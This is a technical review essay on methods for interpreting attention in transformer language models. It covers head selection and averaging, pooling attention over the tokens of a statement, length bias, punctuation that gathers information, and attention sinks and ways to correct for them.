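For training, they averaged the scores of the best three heads in each model and used the average to adjust how strongly reinforcement learning rewarded or penalised each step. Across six maths benchmarks, the 1.5B model's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8% and its responses shrank from 8,005 tokens to 3,114. The same training with only a penalty on overall length produced most of this improvement, reaching 62.2% with 4,046 tokens. Adding the attention scores made responses 23% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

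Xue, Wilson and Xiong (*Counting on Thinking*, 2026) selected heads by how much they attended to one part of the prompt. They showed models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They argue that averaging over all heads would mix attention to the letters with attention that serves other functions. They therefore recorded attention in five layers of each of four models, ranked the heads by their attention to the letters, and kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of that attention. If six heads had shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 6%, 5% and 4%, the rule would keep the first four. In a version with ten games per conversation, the rule kept 15 heads in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model.

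This rule finds heads that attend to the letters but does not separate heads that attend to different letters. In the six-token example, head 1 has 0.45 on the statement tokens and head 2 has 0.18, so head 1 accounts for 71% of the total and the rule also keeps head 2. Averaging the selected heads, as Xue and colleagues do, then gives the mean row again.

Their main result is that attention did not match influence. They estimated each letter's influence on the answer by regressing the model's preference on the letters at each position. When models answered directly, the last letters had far too much influence. When models reasoned in writing first, all positions had nearly equal influence, as correct counting requires. But the final position's attention to the letters hardly changed, and in both cases it was concentrated on the first and last letters. In the reasoning traces that Xue and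 colleagues examined, attention moved through the letters in order while the model wrote down counts, and the final position attended partly to those counts. Selecting better heads does not help if the information reaches the answer through other tokens.

### Choosing and judging heads on the same data

Ranking hundreds of heads on a dataset and reporting the best head's score on that same dataset inflates the score, because part of the best head's lead is luck. Nie and colleagues did this with their 300 questions, though the effect is probably small. If the answers from the 1.5B model's 336 heads were all independent random guesses, the best head would typically score no more than about 60% on 300 questions, far below 95%. Luck could still have determined which of several good heads ranked first.

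They also tried the best head on different questions, taken from a 2024 mathematics competition. They deleted either the 30% of reasoning steps with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest, and had the model write a solution from what was left. Deleting the high-scoring steps made the model less likely to find the answer in 32 attempts, and deleting the low-scoring ones had little effect.

I worry more about the labels than about luck. On easy questions, redundant steps are often checks that come after the model has found the answer, so a head that favoured early steps could rank the steps well. Ranking accuracy doesn't distinguish such a head from one that responds to the content of the steps.

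To avoid selecting heads that scored well by chance, Xue and colleagues chose heads on one half of their data and measured them on the other, then did the reverse. This does not remove another kind of circularity. Heads chosen because they attend to the letters will also do so on new data, so a large share of attention on the letters would be expected. Xue and colleagues therefore used the selected heads only to measure how attention was distributed among the letters. They measured total attention to the current letters across all heads in the recorded layers and found that it was about 4%. One weakness is that they chose the heads from trials with written reasoning and then used the same heads for direct answers, which might rely on other heads.

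Held-out data also can't show whether the selection rule was a good one. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) tested several rules on 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. It ranked heads by their effect in patching, by how well their outputs represented the abstract pattern, and by how closely they matched recordings of human brain activity on the same task. Removing heads in order of their patching effect lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads. The largest difference was 21 points for the pattern ranking and 13 for the brain ranking.

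Selecting heads because they attend to an important-looking symbol can pick heads that the model can largely do without. Pinier and colleagues found a group of heads that attended to the odd symbol out, such as the B in AAABAAA, where people also look. On average, removing these heads hurt performance less than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5% when they removed 800 of these heads, and to below 50% in a typical run when they removed 800 heads at random.

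### When averaging is defensible

Hou and colleagues list averaging among the limitations of their study. They note that heads can have different functions, which matters most when a model is shallow but wide, because it might solve a multi-step problem within a few layers of many heads each. In a deeper model, successive steps can fall in different layers, and averaging within layers keeps them separate. The circuit in Gemma-2-9B partly supports this. Its locating heads are in layers 19 to 23 and its deciding heads are in layers 28 and 30, but the steps in between occupy overlapping layers.

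Averaging is easiest to defend when a probe trained on the averaged weights succeeds, because the mean is computed from the full matrices and any information the probe recovers must also be in them. A failure is less conclusive, because the information might be in the differences between heads. Averaging is also practical when labelled examples are scarce, since it reduces the probe's input for the 100-token LLaMA-7B prompt from 9,216 numbers to 288.

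Averaging also loses little when the heads in a layer have similar rows. In the three-layer model from *A Implies B*, all the heads in the last layer placed most of their attention on the variable in the question whenever the question concerned the simpler rule. Researchers can check how similar the rows are before pooling by summing the max row. A total close to 1 means that the rows are nearly the same. The total in the six-token example is 1.40, so its rows differ.

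## Merging tokens into statements

Averaging over heads leaves one weight per token in each layer, but the labels in a reasoning tree apply to whole statements. For the two language tasks, where most statements contain several tokens, Hou and colleagues therefore treated each statement as one node. They dropped the attention between tokens of the same node and merged all the weights between two nodes into one number.

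The merging needs one rule for the tokens that receive attention and another for the tokens that attend. Hou and colleagues took the mean over a statement's tokens and the maximum over the question's tokens. For a statement $S_i$ with $|S_i|$ tokens and a question Q, this gives

$$B^{(l,h)}_{i}=\max_{q\in Q}\ \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{n\in S_i}A^{(l,h)}_{qn}$$

Suppose the statement and the question have two tokens each. If the first question token gives the statement's tokens 0.10 and 0.30, and the second gives them 0.05 and 0.15, the means are 0.20 and 0.10, and the result is 0.20.

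Hou and colleagues decided against taking the maximum attention over each statement's tokens because it can't distinguish statements that share many words. The rules "If someone is cold then they are rough" and "If someone is rough then they are white" both contain "rough". If a question token gives that word attention of 0.30 in each rule, the maxima are equal. If it also gives 0.10 to "cold", 0.02 to "white" and none to the other words, the means over eight words are 0.05 and 0.04. For the question's tokens, they preferred the maximum because they found it distinguishes better when the input is long.

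### Problems with the 2023 formula

The published formula has its indices in the opposite order from the one above. Hou and colleagues define the first index as the position that attends and the second as the position that receives attention, but their formula puts the statement first and the question second. Taken literally, it measures attention from the statements to the question. The causal mask makes all of those weights zero because the question comes after the statements in their prompts, so Hou and colleagues must have meant the reverse.

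Taking the maximum over question tokens also means that the result no longer depends only on the last token's row. It needs the row of every question token, and might not use the last token's row at all. The ProofWriter prompts end with "True or False?" after the question, and the science prompts end with "The answer is:". Hou and colleagues write these words separately from Q, and if Q excludes them, it also excludes the token from which the model predicts its answer.

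Using the question's rows can capture heads that the last-token view misses, such as the rule-locating heads in *A Implies B*. But the maximum can come from a different question token for each statement. If "Erin" gives an average weight of 0.10 to one statement and 0.01 to another, and "white" does the opposite, the result is 0.10 for both, as if a single token had attended equally to the two statements, when none did.

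The value also depends on whether the heads are averaged before or after taking the maximum. The formula is for a single head, but the size that Hou and colleagues give for the result, L × (statements + 1), has no separate heads. Suppose one head gives a statement 0.40 from the first question token and 0 from the second, and another head does the reverse. Averaging the heads first gives 0.20 for each token, so the maximum is 0.20. Taking each head's maximum first gives 0.40 for both heads, so the average is 0.40. Their text describes averaging first. The formula also does not define the extra entry in the size, which is presumably for the question.

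### Length bias

The head-averaged row of the six-token example shows how much the choice of pooling matters. Its weights are 0.03 and 0.185 on the two tokens of S1 and 0.02 and 0.08 on the two tokens of S2. The last two columns show S1 after adding tokens that receive no attention:

| Pooling over a statement's tokens | S1 | S2 | S1 with two more tokens | S1 with four more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
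| Mean | 0.1075 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Maximum | 0.185 | 0.08 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Sum | 0.215 | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.215 |

When attention is averaged over each statement's tokens, adding two words to S1 nearly eliminates its lead over S2, and adding four puts it behind S2, even though the last token attends to S1 exactly as before.

The sum has the opposite bias and favors longer statements. If a head gives 0.01 to every token, a 20-token statement gets a sum of 0.20 and a 5-token statement gets 0.05, only because of their lengths. The mean is 0.01 for both. The mean is therefore fair when attention spreads evenly over a statement, and the sum when it falls on one or two words.

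Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, faced a smaller version of this choice. They studied BERT, an early language model whose tokens can attend in both directions, and wanted attention between words, about 8% of which BERT splits into several tokens. They summed the weights over the tokens that receive attention and averaged over the tokens that attend:

$$C_{uv}=\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{m\in u}\sum_{n\in v}A_{mn}$$

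Here u and v are words, and $|u|$ is the number of tokens in u. Each row still sums to 1, so each entry is a share of attention. For the statements in the six-token row, the rule gives 0.65 for the start token, 0.215 for S1, 0.10 for S2 and 0.035 for the last token. With the mean, the same entries add up to 0.84, and the total would be lower if the statements were longer.

Length bias could affect the ProofWriter results. In a tree of depth 1, the statements at height 0 are typically short facts, such as "Erin is cold", and the statement at height 1 is a longer rule. If a three-word fact and an eight-word rule each receive 0.24 of the attention, the mean per word is 0.08 for the fact and 0.03 for the rule. A probe predicting height could exploit this difference, which comes from sentence length rather than reasoning.

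Hou and colleagues compared their probe with one trained on the attention of a randomly initialised model, but this baseline probably doesn't remove this clue. Such a model is likely to spread its attention fairly evenly, and the mean of even attention is the same for short and long statements. A probe trained only on statement lengths would be a better check.

### Gathering a statement onto one token

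Merging also hides which word received the attention. A statement-level view of those rule-locating heads would show that they attended to the right rule, but not that they attended to its conclusion.

Dropping the attention inside statements can also hide a step of the computation, because a model may first gather a statement's content onto one of its tokens and then attend only to that token. Suppose that in layer 1 the full stop after "Erin is cold" attends to the three words, and in layer 2 the last token gives 0.50 of its attention to the full stop. At the level of tokens, this looks like attention to punctuation. Merging the full stop with its sentence and summing gives the sentence 0.50, which is a better description. Taking the mean gives it only 0.125, and would give an eight-word rule and its full stop 0.056. The mean is therefore misleading when a model gathers content this way,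 because the attention is concentrated on one token.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found this two-step process in Llama-3.1-8B answering multiple-choice questions. A "gather head" in layer 16 condenses each answer option into the line break that ends it. An "aggregate head" in layer 17 then attends from the end of the prompt to those line breaks, most strongly to the one after the correct option.

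Bick and colleagues tested the two heads in a model with its upper layers and all the other heads in layers 16 and 17 removed. This model scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Disabling either head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing, while scores on tasks that don't require picking a letter stayed at 39%. They also restricted the gather head to attending within each option and the aggregate head to attending to the options' last tokens. Accuracy did not fall, so for this task the last tokens contained enough information about the options.

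The uncut model depended less on these two heads. Its accuracy at recalling one of 20 key-value pairs was 86%, and fell to 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Other heads presumably do some of the same work.

Tokens sometimes gather information from other sentences. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The final token attends directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed", but it also attends to the second "movie", where two heads in layer 7 have already placed information about the sentiment. If tokens are merged into statements, that part of the attention is counted toward the concluding sentence, although the information came from the first one.

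Tigges and colleagues measured how much of this information Pythia-1.4B stores at punctuation. They found a direction in the model's activations that separates positive from negative sentiment, then removed it while the model classified film reviews. Removing it at every token eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. Commas usually end clauses, so the natural unit for merging tokens may sometimes be smaller than a sentence.

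### Full stops in logic puzzles

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) provides the closest evidence to the ProofWriter task. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on RuleTaker, a dataset of facts and rules followed by a question. They then zeroed activations at one layer at a time. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if zeroing the full stops and the question mark ruins accuracy, and sufficient if the model stays accurate when only those tokens keep their activations.

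Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, and the question mark was sufficient on its own from layer 7 on. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the sentences to their full stops, then to the question mark at about layer 7.

A second experiment supports the first of these moves. It replaced the activation at the first full stop, after "Dave is nice", with the one from a prompt that began with "Ben is purple". If the full stop summarises its sentence, the model should then answer questions about Ben. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the other prompt was about 20% in most layers but jumped to around 60% at layer 4. In GPT-2 the share also peaked at layer 4, where replacing the words of the sentence stopped having much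 effect. The swap had little effect on Gemma.

The swap is better evidence than the zeroing. Activations are never all zeros in normal use, so zeroing them may lower accuracy by damaging the model's processing as well as by removing information. The zeroing results also depend on which other tokens remain. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark was sufficient when nearly all other tokens were zeroed, but accuracy fell when the full stops were zeroed and most other words were kept. The swap showed gathering in two models out of three, though, so researchers can't assume that it happens in a new model.

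Heavy attention to a punctuation mark or a separator also doesn't show that the token has gathered information from its statement, because such tokens can act as attention sinks. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. A separator that summarized its passage should attend broadly to it, but more than 90% of the separator's attention went to itself and the other separator. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators would also have had very little effect on BERT's output. Clark and colleagues concluded that a head attends to the separator when the head's usual function doesn't apply. The separator's own attention row showed that it was not a summary, and merging a statement's tokens discards that kind of evidence.

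### Adding explicit markers between sentences

If sentence endings help a model organise information, making them more obvious might improve its answers. Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, inserted an artificial marker after every sentence in the worked examples and the question, and the models then placed markers in their own output too. Accuracy in per cent, without and with the markers, was:

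| Model | School maths | Reading comprehension (DROP) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 73.9 → 81.7 | 38.1 → 50.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.5 → 78.0 | 46.4 → 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.1 → 92.0 | 58.7 → 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.0 → 95.3 | 75.1 → 79.1 |

The two small models gained the most. On MMLU, they improved by 4 to 6 points, while the two large models changed by less than one point.

Two controls suggest that the position of the markers matters. Inserting the same number of markers at random places helped only a little. Inserting them at regular intervals worked best at every 32 or 64 tokens, roughly the length of a typical sentence in the test data, but still did worse than marking the actual sentence boundaries. Inserting them every 4 or 8 tokens was harmful.

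The reason for the gains is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that the last token of each sentence attends much more to the markers than to an average token or ordinary punctuation. They describe the markers as anchors that organise information, but an attention sink would produce the same pattern, and they did not intervene on the markers to test which explanation is right. They also argue that markers help step-by-step reasoning but not recall, because a Llama model fine-tuned with markers gained 1.1 points on MMLU when it reasoned in writing and lost 0.7 when it answered immediately. Yet the largest gains from prompting were on DROP, which they ran without written reasoning.

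Adding markers would make it easy to split a text into statements, but it would also change the input, so the model's attention patterns may differ from those on the original text.

### Where to draw the boundaries

ProofWriter supplies its statements as a list, so Hou and colleagues did not have to find them. Researchers who build matrices of attention between sentences in ordinary prose or long reasoning traces need a rule for splitting the text. Splitting at every full stop breaks a sentence at "St." and a number at its decimal point. Liu and colleagues used a separate neural network to find the sentence boundaries.

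Full stops in abbreviations can also distort attention patterns. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found that the first full stop in a text can act like the start token for later tokens in most of the model's layers, even in "For the second game in a row, St.", where it does not end a sentence. Merging such a full stop into the first statement would credit that statement with attention unrelated to its content.

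Closing punctuation should usually go with the statement it ends. In the multiple-choice questions Bick and colleagues studied, the aggregate head attends to the line break after the correct option. If that line break were grouped with the next option, a reader would conclude that the model had chosen C when it had chosen B.

A more cautious choice is to keep each closing punctuation mark as a separate node until its role is clear. If token 3 in the six-token example is the full stop of S1, then 0.185 of the 0.215 attention on S1 goes to a full stop. How to interpret that attention depends on what token 3 attended to in earlier layers. If it attended to token 2, it may have gathered the content of S1. If it attended mostly to itself or to the start token, the 0.185 probably shouldn't count as attention to S1.

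## Attention that piles up on a few tokens

In the six-token example, the start token is an attention sink. It receives 0.65 of the head-averaged attention, about twice as much as S1 and S2 together. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and counts a token as a sink only if it both attracts a disproportionate share of attention and carries little information. The attention matrix shows only how much attention a token gets, so a column of high weights may belong to a sink or to a token the model needs.

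### Measuring sinks

The most common measure averages a token's column in the attention matrix. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, define it for token k in a text of T tokens as

$$a^{(l,h)}_{k}=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}A^{(l,h)}_{ik}$$

The sum starts at k because earlier positions cannot attend to token k. If the average is above 0.3, the head has a sink at token k. The model's sink rate is the percentage of its heads with a sink at token k.

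The causal mask inflates this measure in short texts. If every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first token would get 1 from the first row, 1/2 from the second, 1/3 from the third and so on, for an average of 0.21 in a text of 16 tokens and 0.07 in a text of 64. Gu and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed length of 64 tokens. Ignoring the mask can exaggerate a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a first-token share of 0.5 in a 160-token text as about eighty times an even split. With the mask, an even split gives the first token about 0.03, so the factor is about 17.

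Gu and colleagues found sink rates at the first token of 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for LLaMA2-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B. Even a model with 14 million parameters had sinks, and most sinks remained when random tokens replaced the text. Other papers measure the first token's share of all attention. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports 52% in GPT-2 Medium. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 80% for the start token in Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 46.7% in a standard model and 4.8% in one whose heads can switch off their own output.

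### Why softmax produces sinks

The leading explanation is that when a head has no relevant token to attend to, it puts most of its weight on a token that barely changes the position's vector. This happens at many positions because heads specialise. The softmax makes the head's weights sum to 1, so the head always adds a weighted average of value vectors, and that average is small when most of the weight is on a token with a very small value vector. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1. A head that gives 0.95 to the first token and 0.05 to the rest adds a vector of length at most 0.145, while a head that attends only to content tokens could add one of length 1. The weight tends to go to the first token because the causal mask makes it the only token that every position can attend to.

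Barbero and colleagues show a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token the smallest, so the head changes the text's vectors very little when it attends to the start token.

Kaul and colleagues tested the explanation by training two GPT-2 models that differed only in the softmax. One had an extra 1 in the softmax's denominator, which lets a head give almost no weight to any token. This reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, with no loss of performance. Luo and colleagues later used the same softmax in *FROST*. In another model, Kaul and colleagues removed the causal mask among the first ten tokens. A sink still formed, but at the fifth token, which supports the view that the mask makes the first token special. Gu and colleagues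 replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently, and found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters.

Training also affects sinks. In Gu and colleagues' small LLaMA-style models, sinks appeared only after one to two thousand training steps. Increasing the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) from 0 to 0.5 raised the sink rate from 15% to 41%. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink from a very small model by changing only its training objective. The sinks in Hou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 may therefore differ from those in the original model.

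### The start token and the first position

Many models put a special start token at the beginning of every text, so the sink could belong to that token or to its position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated the two by swapping the start token with the 16th token. In a second experiment, without a start token, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the causal mask forces the first token to do. The sink rates, in per cent, were:

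| Model | Position 1, start token moved | Position 16, start token moved | Position 16, forced to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92 | 76 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89 | 43 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 64 | 15 |
| Qwen2-7B | – | – | 51 |
| Pythia-1B | – | – | 47 |

Without these changes, the sink rate at position 16 was between 0 and 4%. Both the start token and the first position can therefore produce a sink, and the first position does so at least partly because the token there attends only to itself. Changing the position signal in the first token's key had little effect on four of the five models, but in Mistral-7B it raised the sink rate from 3% to 15%.

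Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace how this happens in Llama models. The first token's attention output contains only its own value vector, while later tokens average several. Averaging different vectors gives a shorter one, so the output is longest at the first position (0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.59 at position 64). Within two layers, the feed-forward networks turn this difference into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is. Heads in later layers can then recognise this vector.

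Removing the start token from the input is therefore a poor way to remove sinks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink rate fell only from 94% to 89%, and it was unchanged from the third layer on. The sink had moved to the first word of the text, where a statement-level view would count it as attention to the first statement. In Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which lets each position attend only to the most recent tokens, so the first position was often out of reach in training.

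### How the sink works in GPT-2

GPT-2 has no start token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the 12-layer version, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors. It also adds a constant vector b, the query bias, to every query in a head. The score of position i for token j, leaving out the scaling, is then

$$(x_iW_Q)\cdot k_j+b\cdot k_j$$

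The second term is the same for every reading position i. It is unusually large for the first token, because the first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position vector into one with a few extreme values, exactly where the query bias has the most effect. Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time and measured the average weight that the second half of each 40-token text placed on the first token:

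| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
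| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the three key columns at the extreme values | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key columns | 0.563 |

The sink depended almost entirely on the first token's processed position signal, and the token's identity made no difference. But sinks also form in models that lack parts of this circuit. Many have no query bias, and Kaul and colleagues still found first-token dominance in a GPT-2 trained without position vectors, though it was weaker. A trained model depends on the circuit it has learned, but a model trained without one of these parts develops sinks through a different mechanism. A correction for sinks that works in one model may therefore fail in another.

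The GPT-2 result complicates interpreting attention in the number-sorting task. The first token in Hou and colleagues' lists was a number, so any sink at the first position would look like attention to that number. The researchers removed heads that focused on fixed positions, which would have included heads that always attend to the first position.

### Over-mixing and massive activations

Barbero and colleagues ask why training would favour idle heads. Attention mixes information between tokens, and in a deep model repeated mixing can make the vectors of different tokens too similar to be useful. Heads that attend mostly to a sink mix less. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors of the other tokens changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. This account adds a reason why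 idleness helps to the softmax explanation of how a head can stay idle. However, the test is confounded because removing the start token may itself disturb the model.

They also argue that sinks are necessary for handling long texts. That now looks too strong, because Qiu and colleagues' gated models have almost no sink and scored more than 10 points higher than ungated ones on a long-context benchmark. A gate can also limit mixing, so the evidence fits the weaker claim that models need some way to suppress a head's output.

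Another account links sinks to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that these values appear in early layers and persist until near the last layer. The normalisation before each attention step turns vectors with such values into nearly constant ones, which heads can easily target. By changing the normalisation, Sun and colleagues suppressed the massive activations but kept the sinks. Kaul and colleagues altered the softmax, which removed the sink but left large activations in place.

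In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the sink in Qwen3 formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, but activations jumped at layer 6 for both groups. Large activations are therefore an unreliable sign of a sink.

### Sinks that carry information

A sink can also pass information to many positions at once. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this broadcasting and contrast it with idling, where the head's output is close to zero. If a sink gets a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector v must satisfy

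$$\|v\|\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a sink, its output has length at most 0.05, and V = 1, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.17. A broadcasting sink instead has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to it.

Fesser and colleagues found both idling and broadcasting sinks in vision models, where tokens are image patches and can attend in both directions. In DINOv2-Giant, sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length. Zeroing an idling sink's value vector changed the model's final output little, but zeroing a broadcasting sink's changed it more. It's less clear how common broadcasting sinks are in language models. The commas in Brinkmann and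 colleagues' tree-search model and the line breaks in Bick and colleagues' multiple-choice study held content gathered from other tokens, and discarding the attention to them as noise would have removed part of the computation.

### Secondary sinks in reasoning traces

Sinks also form far from the start of a text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, studied long reasoning traces on maths problems. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a trace behaved normally up to layer 22. That layer's feed-forward network then gave them long vectors pointing in almost exactly the same direction as the start token's, and they began to attract attention. Such secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and attracted less attention than the first token. The first token's share was lowest in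 the middle layers, where the secondary sinks emerged.

Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks in all five Qwen families they tested and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the same developer, but not in CodeLlama and several other families. Small base models had few or none, and versions with extensive further training on maths had more. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, but their evidence is a comparison of models before and after training, and they leave open whether the sinks affect the text a model writes.

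These secondary sinks are easy to mistake for important reasoning steps, because they occur in the middle layers of models trained to reason and attract attention from many later positions. Suppose a later token gives 0.001 to each token of a 20-token sentence, or 0.020 in total. If one of those tokens is a secondary sink with a weight of 0.05, the total rises to 0.069, and the sentence seems more than three times as important as its neighbours. Wong and colleagues detect these sinks by comparing each token's vector with the start token's and flagging a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) above 0.95. Discarding the first token doesn't remove secondary sinks, and ignoring punctuation misses those that fall on words. A flagged token can hold little about its own sentence, whereas a full stop that has gathered its sentence's content should have a vector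 that varies with that content.

### Dropping the sink and rescaling

The simplest correction is to delete the sink's weight and rescale the others so that they sum to 1. In the six-token example, the result depends on whether this happens before or after averaging the heads:

| Order of steps | S1 | S2 | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the heads, keep the start token | 0.215 | 0.100 | 0.035 |
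| Average the heads, then drop token 1 and rescale | 0.614 | 0.286 | 0.100 |
| Drop token 1 and rescale each head, then average | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.100 |

With the second method, S1 gets more than twice as much attention as S2. With the third, the two are almost equal. The reason is that the heads attend to the content by different amounts. Head 1 gives 0.50 to tokens other than the start token, and head 2 only 0.20. If $c_h$ is this amount and $r_h$ is head h's rescaled row, then averaging first gives

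$$\frac{\sum_h c_h r_h}{\sum_h c_h}$$

while rescaling first gives the plain mean of the $r_h$. Averaging first therefore counts head 1 two and a half times as much as head 2, and rescaling first counts them equally.

The order of averaging and rescaling can even reverse the ranking of S1 and S2. If head 2 were instead nearly idle, giving 0.99 to the start token, 0.009 to S2, and 0.0005 each to S1 and the last token, averaging first would give S1 0.785 and S2 0.116. Rescaling first would give S1 0.425 and S2 0.50, because it raises the idle head's 0.009 to 0.90.

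Rescaling one head's row without the start token gives exactly the weights that the softmax would have produced if that token had been absent and the other scores had stayed the same. The result shows which content the head prefers, however little it attends to any, so it is useful for finding out what a head specialises in. Averaging the heads before rescaling is usually better for estimating which statement a layer draws on, because idle heads then contribute little. Recording the sink's share separately preserves the information that rescaling discards.

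Leaving the weights unscaled causes a different problem for a probe. If the start token's share is 0.65 on one prompt and 0.30 on another, the same preference for S1 over S2 appears as 0.215 and 0.10 on the first and 0.43 and 0.20 on the second. A nearest-neighbour probe could treat these as different patterns. Hou and colleagues' summary for the language tasks has entries only for the statements and the question, so unless they rescaled it, its values would vary with the size of the sink. When attention matrices are multiplied across layers, the effect of the first token compounds, and correcting only the final row does not undo it.

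### Subtracting a baseline

Another correction is to subtract the attention that each position usually gets. A researcher can run the model on many prompts with the same layout but different content and average the attention rows. If the average row for the six-token layout were 0.64, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, subtracting it from the head-averaged row would leave 0.01 for the start token, 0.055 for S1 and −0.06 for S2, meaning that S1 gets more attention than usual and S2 gets less.

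Using an average baseline keeps the first token in the analysis, which helps when it is a content token, as in the number lists. But it assumes the sink is about equally strong on every prompt. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for some prompts and at layer 7 for others, so the average baseline for the layers in between would be wrong for both groups. Secondary sinks appear at different positions in different texts, so an average by position misses them too. Hou and colleagues' comparison with a randomly initialised model does not control for sinks either, because sinks form during training.

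One can also remove the constant term from the attention scores before the softmax. In GPT-2, this means setting the query bias to zero, which left 45% of the sink in place and changed the model.

### Gated attention and mixed designs

Gated attention removes most of the need for a sink by giving each head another way to stay idle. Qiu and colleagues multiply the output Y of a head's attention by values between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position's vector X:

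$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, W holds learned parameters, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate values are near 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, gating cut the first token's share of attention in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. Gated models also did slightly better on most benchmarks, and the gate added less than 2% to the running time. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that production models such as Qwen3-Next have adopted the method.

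Gating makes attention matrices look cleaner, but the matrices no longer show how much each head contributes. In an ordinary model, a head that gives 0.95 to the start token is visibly idle. A gated head could give 0.80 to S1 while its gate values are near 0.01, so it would appear to use S1 heavily even though the gate removes most of its output. Researchers therefore need to save the gate values along with the attention weights. If the gate is one number per head, they can multiply the attention row by it. Qiu and colleagues' best version has a separate gate value for each coordinate of the output, so no single number gives the exact correction.

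Gating may also leave some sinks in place. In vision models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated idling sinks but increased broadcasting ones. In models of about a million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the published reduction in sinks, so the effect may depend on scale.

Models that mix several types of attention need different measures in different layers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS alternates between layers with full attention and layers with sliding-window attention. Yang and Song point out that in the sliding-window layers, the first token's weight is zero by design once it falls outside the window. The same is true of any statement that far back, so a zero weight in these layers doesn't show whether the statement matters.

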